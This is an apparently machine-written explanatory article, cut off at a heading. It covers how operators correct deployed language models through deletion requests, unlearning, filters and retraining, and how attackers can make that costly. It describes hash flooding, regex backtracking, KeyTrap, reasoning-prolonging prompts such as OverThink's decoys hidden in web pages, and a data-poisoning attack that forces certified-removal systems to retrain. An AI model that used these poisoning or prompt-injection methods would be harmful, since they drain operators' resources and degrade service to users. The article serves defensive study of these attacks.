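# Attacks that make deployed AI models costly to correct

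## How deployed models are corrected on request

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, computes its answers from billions of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these weights until the model predicts its training text well. Once the model is open to the public, the company that runs it (its operator) keeps receiving demands to change it. People want their personal data removed, publishers send takedown notices demanding that specific content no longer appear, users mark answers as bad, and researchers report faults. The law requires operators to act on some of these demands. The correction pipeline is the series of steps from such a demand to a changed model: intake, checking, update, testing and release.

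Attackers can use the same channels. A request that takes five minutes to write might occupy a reviewer for a day, trigger a large computation, or leave the model worse than before. Whether a request can do this depends on what the operator does at each stage and how much time and computation that stage takes.

### Intake and checking

Suppose a nurse finds that ChatGPT gives out her home address. She wants to make a deletion request, which is a demand that the operator remove specified data and its influence on a model. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* offers a narrower option, a form for asking the company to keep the address out of ChatGPT's responses. She doesn't need an account, but she must provide proof of identity, links to the chats in which the address appeared, and detailed reasons. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),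 the EU's privacy law, an operator typically has one month to comply and can extend that by two months, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). Taking in a request requires little of the operator beyond providing the form and checking the person's identity.

Checking a request takes more work because it requires judgement. OpenAI weighs each request case by case, considering whether the person has a public role, how old and how sensitive the information is, whether it comes from an official source, and whether the public has an interest in it. No single factor is decisive. A surgeon's request about an old malpractice finding, with two hundred pages of court papers attached, is harder to judge than a request about a private person's address, so the sender has some influence over how long the review takes. OpenAI limits the work by declining to investigate disputed facts, but a person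 or a system still has to assess the evidence.

The operator must then work out what the model holds about the nurse, and cannot do so from the training data alone. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short paper* that a model may fail to memorise a record it was trained on, and may also produce facts that no record contained. Developers can plant random strings, called "canaries", in the training data and later test whether the model leaks them, but this measures the model's general tendency to leak rather than what it holds about the nurse. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, accepts that developers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, likewise tells requesters that its ability to find an individual's data is limited, and asks them for screenshots, prompts and web addresses.

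Even searching the training data is laborious. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of academic experts and privacy regulators hosted by the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum. The experts noted that people write the same address in many ways and that a developer would have to find each instance. Classifiers can do this for one book or one person, but the expense makes it hard to do for everybody.

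### Why weights are harder to clean than a database

A program can delete an address from a database by finding its row and removing it, without changing the rest of the table. OpenAI handles many deletions of this kind. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, of which the company denied 12,728, with an average response time under 72 hours. These requests were probably about account data, since the only reason OpenAI mentions for denying them is trouble verifying an account.

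A model's weights contain no separate record of each training example that could be deleted. Each example shifts many weights slightly, and the shift depends on where earlier examples left them, so reversing one example's shift would not undo its effect on all the later ones. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) call this entanglement in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, and it leaves retraining as the generic remedy. Unrelated facts also often share overlapping weights, as *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) explains, so a change aimed at one can disturb another. The experts at the roundtable gave the example of a developer who removes dangerous knowledge about bioweapons and finds that the model has become worse at science, or even at writing essays.

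The expense comes from the way training mixes data, and a different design can avoid most of it. Tavory and colleagues at Meta train a small base model on a fraction of the data, typically 1% or less, and freeze it. The system then assigns all the data to bins that store only sums and counts of the base model's errors. To delete an example outside the small fraction, the system subtracts its contribution, and the result is identical to a rebuild without that example. Deleting an example inside the fraction still requires a rebuild. If the fraction is ρ, subtraction costs c and a rebuild costs R, the expected cost of deleting a randomly chosen example is (1 − ρ)c + ρR. The researchers tested the design on 15 benchmark datasets of images, text and tables. These prediction tasks are far simpler than running a chatbot. Fully deleting an example also reduced accuracy somewhat.

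### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give the standard definitions in *Position*. They divide the training data D into the forget set F, which is to be removed, and the retain set R, whose influence should stay. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of examples, so the same data can produce many models. The definitions therefore compare probability distributions over models.

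Unlearning is exact if the distribution of the corrected model equals the distribution that training on R alone would give. It is approximate if the two are merely close, under some stated measure of distance. One common measure uses two small numbers, ε and δ. Write U for the unlearned model and V for the retrained one. For every set S of possible models, the method must satisfy

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[V ∈ S] + δ,

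and the same inequality with U and V exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under unlearning than under retraining. With both at zero the unlearning is exact. Many approximate methods come with no proved bound of this kind, and only tests can show how close they get.

The simplest of them, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. Ordinary training raises the probability the model gives to its training text; gradient ascent lowers it for the text in the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe the usual form, which minimises

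(average of log p over F) + λ · (loss on R),

where p is the probability of the text to be forgotten and the second term penalises damage to everything else. The trouble lies in the first term. As p approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit, so the procedure can keep pushing long after the address has gone, and the model's general ability can collapse. A variant, negative preference optimisation, gives less weight to an example as its probability drops, which slows the collapse.

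*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that efficient methods which make local changes to existing weights cannot in general match a retrained model, even with better tuning, because their result depends on the order of the model's training stages. A developer who wants the exact result from an ordinary language model must therefore retrain it, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights.

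### Filters, edits, feedback and full retraining

Most corrections are not unlearning in this sense. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it and blocks the nurse's address. A similar filter can screen the user's question. Filters are quick to install and easy to remove, but they leave the weights unchanged, so anyone who gets around them can still obtain the address. Developers can also train the model to decline such questions. This changes the weights, but it is meant only to change the answer, not to remove the address from the model.

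A targeted edit tries to change one association inside the model, say between the nurse's name and her street. This requires a map of which components carry the fact. Making the map is hard for a large model, and *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* adds that every update alters the internal structure, so the developer would have to redo the mapping each time. It concludes that the approach is infeasible for production models. For an operator with a steady stream of requests, the repeated mapping matters more than the effort of a single edit.

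Feedback training changes behaviour more broadly. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes a version in which the model generates several responses to a prompt, human reviewers judge them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and further training makes the better kind of response more likely. User comments can enter the same process. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that trained teams review feedback, and that Google keeps it for up to three years and uses it to improve its machine-learning technologies. A complaint about one answer can therefore affect how a later model answers many other people.

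Full retraining starts again from data without the nurse's address. It gives the strongest guarantee about what went into the model, but a weaker one about what comes out. Gray and Smith illustrate this with two sentences, one placing Lucy at John's house on Saturday and the other placing John's house in Washington. A model can combine them to infer that Lucy was in Washington, and a retrained model could work out the nurse's address in the same way. To spread the cost of retraining, an operator can collect requests and retrain periodically. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that the French authority allows this, though it delays corrections. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the authority expects robust output filters.

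### Testing and release

A corrected model needs testing before release. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, set out three conditions for passing: the target has little remaining influence, the model retains enough ability, and little else changes. The first condition must hold for every path by which the information could emerge, every kind of recovery attempt in the test plan, and every date on which the operator checks. With five paths, four kinds of attempt and three dates, testing the removal of one address would take sixty measurements.

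Shortcuts for unlearning are risky because the removed material can return. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing a prompt, switching to another language, training the model a little further or even compressing its weights brought back supposedly forgotten material. Later corrections can also restore it, so a careful operator retests old removals after each new one, and the amount of testing grows with the number of past requests. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard mechanism for verifying unlearning.

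Correcting a model takes more work once it has been released. Copies of the address may remain in search indexes, caches or a chatbot's stored memories, and other companies may have built their own models on the old weights. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derived models "models in the dark" when nobody can trace them properly. If the operator trains its model continually, each version inherits from the one before, so one valid request can require correcting a series of successors.

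### What large developers do in 2026

No large developer has publicly documented a system that unlearns data from a deployed model in response to individual requests. The clearest evidence on practice is from the 2025 roundtable, whose experts agreed that developers were not routinely using exact or approximate unlearning and that most relied on suppression filters. That evidence is more than a year old and comes mainly from academics, but nothing on the companies' own pages suggests a change. OpenAI commits to stopping information from appearing in responses, and Anthropic refers to techniques that make Claude less likely to reproduce training data, but neither names its methods. Google accepts objections and requests to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, and elsewhere in its notice mentions updating safety classifiers and model filters.

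Developers also correct the training data for the next model, which is far cheaper than correcting the current one. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The deletion does not change the weights of models already trained on that conversation. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* accepts that operators can sometimes refuse a correction request because of cost or technical impossibility.

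Research on attacks that force an unlearning system to retrain is evidence about a design that companies might adopt. In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad recommend that companies pair exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests with light filters for daily use. Today, however, the nurse's request more probably leads to a filter or a similar form of suppression. In that case, an attacker could mainly increase the work of review, filter upkeep and testing.

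### Who can send requests, and what harm they can do

*Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people who contribute training data, people who may request unlearning, and people who only use the model. One person can be all three. An attacker in that position has the most options, since someone who contributed poisoned data (data altered to cause a later effect) can choose when to ask for its removal. In practice, companies accept input from a fairly wide range of people. OpenAI accepts requests from people without accounts and from authorised representatives, Google handles removal requests from holders of intellectual property, and any user can send feedback.

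Hostile requests can do three kinds of harm. First, the sender can choose data or wording that makes a request take much more computation; Liu and colleagues list increased computation among attackers' possible goals. Second, attackers can flood the operator with requests, each of which may be ordinary. Third, a correction may take little computation but damage the model. Xu and colleagues cite attacks in which malicious requests or prepared data made a system remove too much, weakened its refusal of dangerous questions, or activated a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

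The cost ratio, which is the cost a request imposes on the operator divided by its cost to the attacker, helps to compare these corrections. In an invented example, a false request costs its sender $5 in time, and the operator spends $20 on review and $5 on a filter rule and its tests, so the ratio is 25/5, or 5. If the request instead forced the operator to retrain a small model for $50,000, the ratio would be 50,020/5, or about 10,000. If the operator could wait and cover a thousand requests with one retraining, each request's share of the retraining cost would be $50, and the ratio would fall to 70/5, or 14.

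Flooding raises both sides' total costs without changing the ratio. Ten thousand of the filter requests would cost the attacker $50,000 and the operator $250,000, still a ratio of 5. Damage is harder to measure this way, because somebody must first put a price on the lost quality and on the repair. The attacker's costs also include preparation. If finding the one request that forces a retraining takes $20,000 of experiments, and the request works only once, the ratio drops from about 10,000 to 2.5.

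## Algorithmic complexity attacks in ordinary software

Programmers usually choose an algorithm for its speed on typical input, but many popular algorithms have a much slower worst case that typical input almost never triggers. In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker chooses input that triggers it. Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, normally takes time proportional to n log n to sort n items, but *Avoid Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* gives its worst case as n². For 10,000 items, that is roughly 130,000 steps normally and 100 million in the worst case.

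*Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) presented these attacks as a new class of denial-of-service attacks, which stop a system from serving its users. The paper focused on hash tables, which almost every large program uses.

### How a hash table slows down

A hash table lets a program find a stored item almost at once. A web server might store a form's contents in one, so that it can use the field name "email" to look up the address the user typed. A hash function turns the field name, called the key, into a number. The program divides that number by the number of slots in the table, called buckets, and uses the remainder to choose a bucket. In a table with eight buckets, a key with the hash 29 goes into bucket 5.

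Different keys can land in the same bucket, so each bucket holds a list. Before adding a key, the program compares it with every key already on the list, in case it is a duplicate. If the keys spread evenly, the lists stay short. If all n keys collide in one bucket, the first needs no comparison, the second needs one, the third needs two, and the total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2,

or about n²/2. For n = 10,000 this comes to 49,995,000 comparisons. The same keys spread at random over 10,000 buckets would need about 5,000. An attacker who doubles the number of colliding keys sends twice as much data and causes four times as much work.

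With b buckets, the chance that n random keys all share one bucket is (1/b)^(n−1), which is negligible in any real table. But an attacker who knows the hash function can choose keys that collide. The functions in common use in 2003 were built for speed and kept only 32 bits of internal state while reading a key. Crosby and Wallach looked for short strings that return this state to its starting value, because all keys made by joining such strings have the same hash. In half an hour on an ordinary PC, they found 46 of these strings for one version of the programming language Perl. Joining them in threes gave 46³, or 97,336, colliding keys.

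### What Crosby and Wallach measured

Loading about 90,000 keys chosen to collide took 6,506 seconds in an older version of Perl and 6,838 seconds, almost two hours, in a newer version with a different hash function. Keys made for one version loaded in less than two seconds in the other, more than three thousand times faster, so the amount of data cannot explain the delay.

Half an hour of processor time spent searching for keys caused about 1.8 hours of work on the victim's machine, a ratio of only 3.6 on first use. But the keys keep working until somebody changes the hash function, so the attacker can spread the search over many attacks. After a hundred uses the ratio would be about 360, ignoring the small amount of work needed to send the keys.

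The second target was Bro, a program that watches a network for signs of intrusion. Bro used a hash table to spot outsiders probing many ports, the numbered entry points of a computer. It normally processed about 1,200 packets a second, but only 24 when the packets collided in the table. Crosby and Wallach sent it colliding packets at 16 kilobits a second, less than a dial-up modem could carry, and Bro dropped 31% of its traffic. When they sent the packets in a more damaging order, it dropped 71%. With ten times the bandwidth but no special ordering, it dropped 78%. An intruder could attack the network unobserved while Bro was dropping traffic.

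Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages to deliver them quickly, suffered far less. It took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses and 10.55 minutes to load random ones. The attack added about 1.7 milliseconds to requests that already took about 4.4, and Crosby and Wallach conceded that this was no "smoking gun". A slow worst case in one component does serious harm only when that component takes up most of the total running time.

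### Three conditions for an attack

Crosby and Wallach set out three requirements:

1. The hash function is deterministic, and the attacker knows it.
2. The attacker can supply or predict all the input to the function.
3. Enough of that input gets through to slow the system noticeably.

Replacing "hash function" with "the rule that decides how much work a request causes" turns these conditions into a test for any system that takes requests, including one that corrects an AI model.

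Algorithmic complexity attacks can fail for several reasons. Squid normally mixed a counter into its keys, which made them hard to predict, although an attacker could make it leave the counter out. The Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request by default, so even a quadratic-time algorithm had little work to do. Programmers can also add a secret key to the hash function or choose an algorithm with a guaranteed running time.

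Crosby and Wallach assumed that the attacker had the program's source code, which was available for Perl, Bro and Squid. Someone attacking a closed system would first have to learn its behaviour by experiment, which adds to the work of preparing the attack.

### Hash flooding since 2011

Perl's developers responded to the 2003 paper by making their hash function random, and the main version of Ruby followed in 2008, but most other languages did not. *Web programming languages and platforms - DoS through hash table* (Klink and Wälde, December 2011) showed that Java, PHP, Python, Microsoft's ASP.NET and older versions of Ruby still had the weakness. Web platforms built on these languages automatically put the fields of a submitted form into a hash table, so anybody who could submit a form could supply the keys. Engineers call this attack hash flooding, although a single request may be enough.

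One two-megabyte form occupied Tomcat, a Java web server, for about 44 minutes of processor time, and typical Ruby frameworks for about six hours. An attacker sending six kilobits a second could keep one processor core busy on Tomcat indefinitely. Ruby's developers fixed the flaw with a randomised hash function. Tomcat's developers instead limited each request to 10,000 fields by default, and PHP's developers added a similar cap (CERT/CC, 2011). Two megabytes can hold roughly 200,000 ten-character field names, enough for 20 billion comparisons, and Tomcat's cap reduces that worst case to the 50 million calculated above.

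Barisani (2011), in *multiple implementations denial-of-service via hash algorithm collision*, described the flaw as "practically identical" to the one published in 2003, so most of the affected projects had had eight years' warning. Oracle decided that Java itself needed no change and left the matter to web server makers.

The weakness has returned even in software that had been protected against it. Node.js's *July 2025 Security Releases* (2025) describes a new hash function in V8, the JavaScript engine that Node.js uses to run web servers. The function used a secret starting value, or seed, but attackers could produce collisions without knowing it. The Node.js team rated this a high-severity vulnerability, although V8's developers did not consider it a security flaw. In March 2026, a Node.js notice on the Openwall (2026) mailing list described another case, in which V8 hashed strings that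 look like whole numbers to their numeric value, making collisions trivial to predict. In both cases, the attacker knew enough about the function to satisfy the first condition, despite the general use of a secret seed.

### Regular expressions and the Cloudflare outage

A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, such as "five digits followed by a space". Many programs match patterns by backtracking. They try one way of fitting the text to the pattern and, if it fails, return to the last choice and try another. Some patterns allow a huge number of choices.

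*SoK: A Literature and Engineering Review of Regular Expression Denial of Service* (Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples of patterns that can be slow to match. The pattern a\*a\* means any number of a's followed by any number of a's. On a long run of a's that ends in b, the program tries each way of dividing the run between the two parts, and the number of steps grows as n², where n is the length of the text. The pattern (aa\*)\* means any number of groups of one or more a's, and the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ. For a text of 30 characters, the first pattern takes about 900 steps and the second takes more than a billion.

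An attack needs a program that matches patterns by backtracking, a vulnerable pattern, and a way to get text chosen by the attacker to that pattern. These requirements closely match Crosby and Wallach's conditions, and the third is often the hardest to meet. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a study that found 339 of 2,846 popular websites vulnerable. They also note that in another study a ten-second delay required inputs of 100,000 to a million characters, whereas two common web servers limit request headers to about 8,000. Form submissions can be much longer. Bhuiyan and colleagues knew of no public description of a real denial-of-service attack that used this weakness, so the laboratory results are better evidence that such attacks are possible than that attackers use them.

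The fix has existed since 1968, when Ken Thompson published a method that follows all possible matches at once and takes time proportional to the length of the text. Go and Rust use this method by default. Bhuiyan and colleagues found partial defences in JavaScript, Ruby, C#, Java, PHP and Perl, and none in Python's standard engine. Thompson's method cannot handle some advanced features that programmers like, which is one reason backtracking is still used.

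The best-known failure, an outage at Cloudflare on 2 July 2019, was accidental. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, had added a pattern to its firewall to catch a type of web attack. Checking ordinary traffic against the pattern required so much backtracking that processors across the network reached their limit. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) reports that the company lost 80% of its traffic during the 27-minute outage. A simplified version of the pattern took 23 steps on a three-character text and 555 on a 22-character text. Cloudflare restored a limit on processor use that it had mistakenly removed weeks earlier, and planned to move to pattern-matching software with guaranteed running times.

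The cause matters for correcting AI models because the faulty pattern was itself a protective update. Cloudflare's tests checked that new rules blocked the right requests, but did not measure how much processor time the rules used. The company normally released software in stages, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new threats. An AI operator that hurriedly adds output filters in response to reports could make the same mistake without any attacker.

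### KeyTrap

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of servers. Programs called resolvers look up these addresses for users. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds digital signatures so that a resolver can detect forged answers.

Each signature carries a short tag that identifies which key the resolver should use to check it. Two keys can have the same tag, so the standard requires the resolver to try every key that matches. If there are several signatures, the standard recommends trying each until one proves valid. These rules keep websites reachable while their owners change keys or when some of the data is wrong. But if an answer contains k matching keys and s invalid signatures, the resolver makes k × s checks before it stops.

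In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) exploited this multiplication in an attack they called KeyTrap. Their answer held 582 keys with the same tag and 340 invalid signatures, so trying every key on every signature took 197,880 checks. Making the signatures took almost no work, since they did not have to be valid. On the Unbound resolver, the attack raised the number of processor instructions from about 811,500 to 1.725 trillion, roughly a two-millionfold increase. Most of the resolvers they timed stalled for about three minutes or longer after a single request. BIND 9, which is very widely used, stalled for 16 hours because it reread the list of keys from the start whenever it needed the next one.

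KeyTrap easily meets all three conditions. The rules are public, anyone can register a domain and fill it with chosen keys, and the whole attack fits into one answer. Yet although the requirement to try every key had been in the standard since 1999, and some experts had worried about keys with matching tags, software makers issued no patches until somebody demonstrated a practical attack.

The repair took several attempts. One early patch stopped a lookup after 32 failed checks, so the researchers spread the work over many lookups. BIND 9's developers then allowed no failures, so the researchers switched to a calculation that resolvers make before they check signatures. A third patch also limited the number of keys with matching tags, but the researchers got around it with valid signatures, which didn't count as failures. The first patch to withstand their attacks also capped the total number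 of checks for the type of request they had used.

ISC, the maker of BIND, published its advisory, *KeyTrap* (2024), on 13 February 2024, more than three months after the researchers first reported the flaw. The patches depart from the DNSSEC standard and do not completely remove the asymmetry. On a patched version of Unbound under full load, one attack request still displaced about eight ordinary ones, compared with about two million before the patch.

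KeyTrap uses so much computation because the software it attacks tries every combination before giving up, and a careful correction pipeline may have a similar policy. The test plan described earlier also multiplies its numbers together, but the operator sets those numbers. The plan would be open to a similar attack only if a requester could increase them, for example by listing hundreds of ways an address might appear.

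### Flooding and slow answers

Flooding leaves the ratio of the operator's cost to the attacker's unchanged, as the earlier example of filter requests showed, but colliding keys raise it. If sending one key costs a, an attacker spends na to send n colliding keys. If one comparison costs c, the operator spends about cn²/2 to process them. The ratio is therefore about cn/(2a), which grows with n.

Ordinary random packets would overwhelm Bro at about 400 kilobits a second, but colliding packets did so at 16, a twenty-fifth of the bandwidth. An attack that uses so little traffic can get past a limit on the number of requests. Heftrig and colleagues, for example, kept an Unbound resolver with four processing threads out of action for two hours with only 13 requests every 90 seconds.

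An attack can also combine high volume with requests that each take a lot of work to process. Once a patch made a resolver stop after 32 failed checks, the researchers needed 150 requests a second to stall it, because each request now caused less work.

Attacks that increase the computation needed to answer are closer to algorithmic complexity attacks. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every extra word takes computation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which such models produced long, repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. The *ReasoningBomb* (2026) attack uses prompts designed to make the reasoning as long as possible. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the resulting outputs averaged 18,759 tokens (words or pieces of words), six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions.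 Another attack, OverThink, hides decoy problems in web pages that the model reads while answering, and increased the amount of reasoning up to 46-fold.

These prompts make a model more expensive to serve, but not to correct. The computation ends when the model finishes or reaches its length limit, and the weights stay the same, so the operator has nothing to retrain, test or release. The distinction is less clear if the operator uses a reasoning model to read incoming deletion requests. A request written to prolong that model's reasoning would make checking more expensive, even if the operator rejected it.

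## Deletion requests that trigger full retraining

An unlearning system can save time by answering most deletion requests with a quick, slightly inaccurate update, and retraining the model only when the inaccuracies have built up too far. Such a system is usually fast, but its worst case is slow. The best-studied example is certified removal, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues developed in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019). It is approximate unlearning with a proof that the updated model satisfies the earlier inequality with ε and δ.

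### The quick update

Certified removal works on linear models, such as logistic regression. A logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s in 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 weights, one for each pixel. To classify an image, the model multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

Training looks for the list of weights, θ, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

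L(θ) = Σ [ℓ(θ·x, y) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²] + b·θ.

The sum runs over all training examples. In each example, x is the list of pixel values, y is the correct label, θ·x is the total just described, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The regularisation term, which contains λ, penalises large weights (‖θ‖ is the length of θ), which limits how much any single example can affect the model. The last term adds noise using b, a list of random numbers that the operator draws before training from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

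L is convex, which here means that it has the shape of a bowl with one lowest point. At that point the slope is zero in every direction, because the pulls of all the examples and the noise cancel out. When the operator deletes the forget set, its pull disappears and the lowest point moves. The quick update estimates the new position with one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding the bottom of a curve:

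Δθ = H⁻¹g, and then θ ← θ + Δθ.

Here g is the forget set's contribution to the gradient at the old weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves once the forget set is removed. The step Δθ is large when the deleted data strongly influenced the model.

In Guo and colleagues' test on the 3s and 8s, an update took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6 seconds, 390 times as long. For a classifier of film reviews, training took about 870 times as long as an update.

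### The error bound and the threshold

A Newton step lands exactly on the new minimum if the loss has the same curvature everywhere. This is true of least-squares regression, so deleting data from such a model leaves no error. In logistic regression the curvature varies, so the step misses slightly. The slope where it lands is not quite zero, and its direction can reveal something about the deleted data. The noise b hides this information as long as the slope is small.

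The system therefore keeps a running upper bound on the size of the remaining slope, called β. It starts at zero, and each deletion adds to it:

β ← β + γ ‖X‖ ‖Δθ‖ ‖XΔθ‖.

The constant γ limits how quickly the curvature of ℓ can change, and equals 1/4 for logistic regression. X is a table of the remaining examples, one per row, and ‖X‖ is the largest factor by which multiplying by X can lengthen a list of numbers. ‖Δθ‖ is the length of the step, and ‖XΔθ‖ measures how much the step changes the model's totals for the remaining examples. The system discards the update and retrains from scratch when

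β > σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ)).

More noise hides a larger error, so the threshold rises with σ. A stricter guarantee, with a smaller ε or δ, lowers it. With ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and σ = 10, the threshold is about 2.28. Retraining with fresh noise resets β to zero. The retrain interval is the number of deletion requests the system handles by quick updates before it has to retrain.

The step Δθ appears twice in the formula for β, so deleted data with twice the influence uses up four times as much of the allowance. Some examples naturally have high influence. Guo and colleagues found that it was highest for oddly shaped 3s and 8s and lowest for typical ones.

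An operator might prefer to count every deletion at the same worst-case amount, so that nobody could affect when the system retrains. Guo and colleagues derive such a bound, 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)), where n is the number of training examples and C is the steepest slope one example can contribute, which is 1 for logistic regression. For about 12,000 images and λ = 0.001, the bound is roughly 83, far above the threshold of 2.28, so the system would retrain at every request. The bound that depends on the data is several orders of magnitude smaller. Certified removal is fast only because it measures the influence of the specific data in each request, and the person who contributed the data can affect that measurement.

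### The slow-down attack

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this dependence. The attacker contributes poisoned data to the training set. Once the operator has trained the model, the attacker requests the deletion of that data, one example at a time. Each deletion raises β by an unusually large amount, so the operator must retrain sooner. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes this as the first data-poisoning attack aimed at the efficiency of unlearning.

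Write P for the poisoned data and K for everybody else's. The attacker wants to solve this problem:

maximise C(θ̂, P) over all choices of P,

subject to θ̂ = the model expected from training on K and P together,

and g_j(P) ≤ 0 for every j.

C is the attacker's estimate of the computation needed to delete P. Marchant and colleagues used the increase in β, or a simpler substitute, as this estimate. The conditions g_j keep the poisoned data inconspicuous, for instance by requiring valid pixel values and keeping each image close to a genuine one. The first constraint makes the problem hard because every change to P also changes the model that the operator will later delete it from. The problem generally can't be solved exactly, but approximate solutions turned out to be good enough.

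Marchant and colleagues assumed an operator who checks that values are valid and sometimes looks through the data by hand. The poisoned examples kept their correct labels. In the main tests, changes to an image could average at most 5% of the brightness range per pixel.

### Results on four datasets

The tests used logistic regression on four datasets: MNIST (ten handwritten digits), Binary-MNIST (only the 3s and 8s), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and smartphone sensor recordings of people doing six kinds of activity. Marchant and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times and reported averages. The last two columns of the table show the average computation per request, calculated from their retrain intervals assuming that a quick update takes 1 unit and a retraining takes 1,000.

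| Dataset | Retrain interval, ordinary data | Retrain interval, poisoned data | Fall | Average cost, ordinary | Average cost, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% | 15 | 52 |
| Binary-MNIST | 132 | 8.15 | 94% | 8.5 | 110 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67% | 9.3 | 26 |
| Activity data | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% | 24 | 101 |

The poisoned data barely affected the model's accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 95.4% on Binary-MNIST and fell from 83.8% to 83.6% on the activity data, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning before the deletion requests arrived.

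The attack on Binary-MNIST shortened the retrain interval by a factor of 16 using only 20 poisoned images among about 12,000. Because β grows with the square of an image's influence, each poisoned image had to be only about four times as influential as an ordinary one.

Disguising the images weakened the attack only slightly. With no limit on the changes, the retrain interval fell to 3.54, but the images no longer looked like digits. With the 5% limit, it fell to 8.15. Only a much tighter limit, 0.5% per pixel, substantially protected the operator, and the interval still fell to 72.3, a little over half its normal length.

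### What the attack costs each side

The average costs in the table follow from a short calculation. On Binary-MNIST, the system handles 132 ordinary requests at a cost of 1 each, and the next one triggers a retraining at 1,000. The average over the 133 requests is

(132 + 1,000)/133 ≈ 8.5.

With poisoned data, the average deletion takes as much computation as (8.15 + 1,000)/9.15, or about 110, updates, which is 13 times the average with clean data. The 1,000 comes from Marchant and colleagues, who say a retraining takes three orders of magnitude more computation than an update. With the ratio of 390 from the timings for the 3s and 8s, the average would rise from 3.9 updates to about 44, or 11 times as much.

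An operator under attack would still spend only about a ninth as much on retraining as one that retrained for every request. The attack does more damage when the operator has tuned the system for accuracy. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the model reached 96.8% accuracy, the highest in the tests, but the attack cut the retrain interval from 5.8 to zero, so the first poisoned request triggered retraining.

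The results so far count requests up to the first retraining. In a longer test on Binary-MNIST, Marchant and colleagues submitted 500 deletion requests in a row, all for poisoned images. Of these, 7.69% triggered retraining, compared with 0.656% of requests for ordinary images. At the same prices, this raises the average cost per request from about 7.6 to 78. The increase is smaller than in the first test, although retraining became more frequent as the requests went on. Marchant and colleagues think retraining became more frequent because each deletion brought the operator's model closer to the one the attacker had used to prepare the images. With the settings tuned for accuracy, 37.8% of the poisoned requests triggered retraining, compared with 16.3% of ordinary ones.

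The attack also takes work to prepare. Preparing the 20 images took 8.72 seconds on a graphics processor. Deleting them would trigger about two retrainings, which would take about 31 seconds if each took the 15.6 seconds that Guo and colleagues measured. That is about 3.6 times the preparation time, but the comparison is only a rough guide because the two teams used different equipment. It also leaves out the work of contributing the images and writing the requests. Unlike colliding keys, the images can't be reused. Once the operator has deleted them, a new attack needs new images in a later training run.

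A larger model would make each retraining more expensive for the operator, but it would probably also make the attack more expensive to prepare, since the attacker needs a similar model. Suppose that training this substitute costs a sixth as much as training the real model, and that the attack triggers two retrainings. The operator would then spend about 12 times as much as the attacker, before counting any other work by the attacker. As long as the substitute costs a sixth as much as the real model, this ratio depends on how many retrainings the attacker can trigger and not on the size of the model.

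### Stronger regularisation

The operator can make the model less sensitive to individual examples by increasing λ. On Binary-MNIST, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.01 lengthened the normal retrain interval from 132 to 1,640. Under attack, the interval at the higher λ was 512, almost four times the original interval without an attack, and the average cost per request was about 3.

This protection reduced accuracy from 95.4% to 92.6%, so the model made about 60% more mistakes whether or not anybody attacked it. That may be worthwhile for a classifier that faces many hostile deletions, but an operator who expects few would accept constant extra errors to prevent a rare expense. Guo and colleagues observed a similar tradeoff without any attacker. A photograph classifier could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

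### The three conditions

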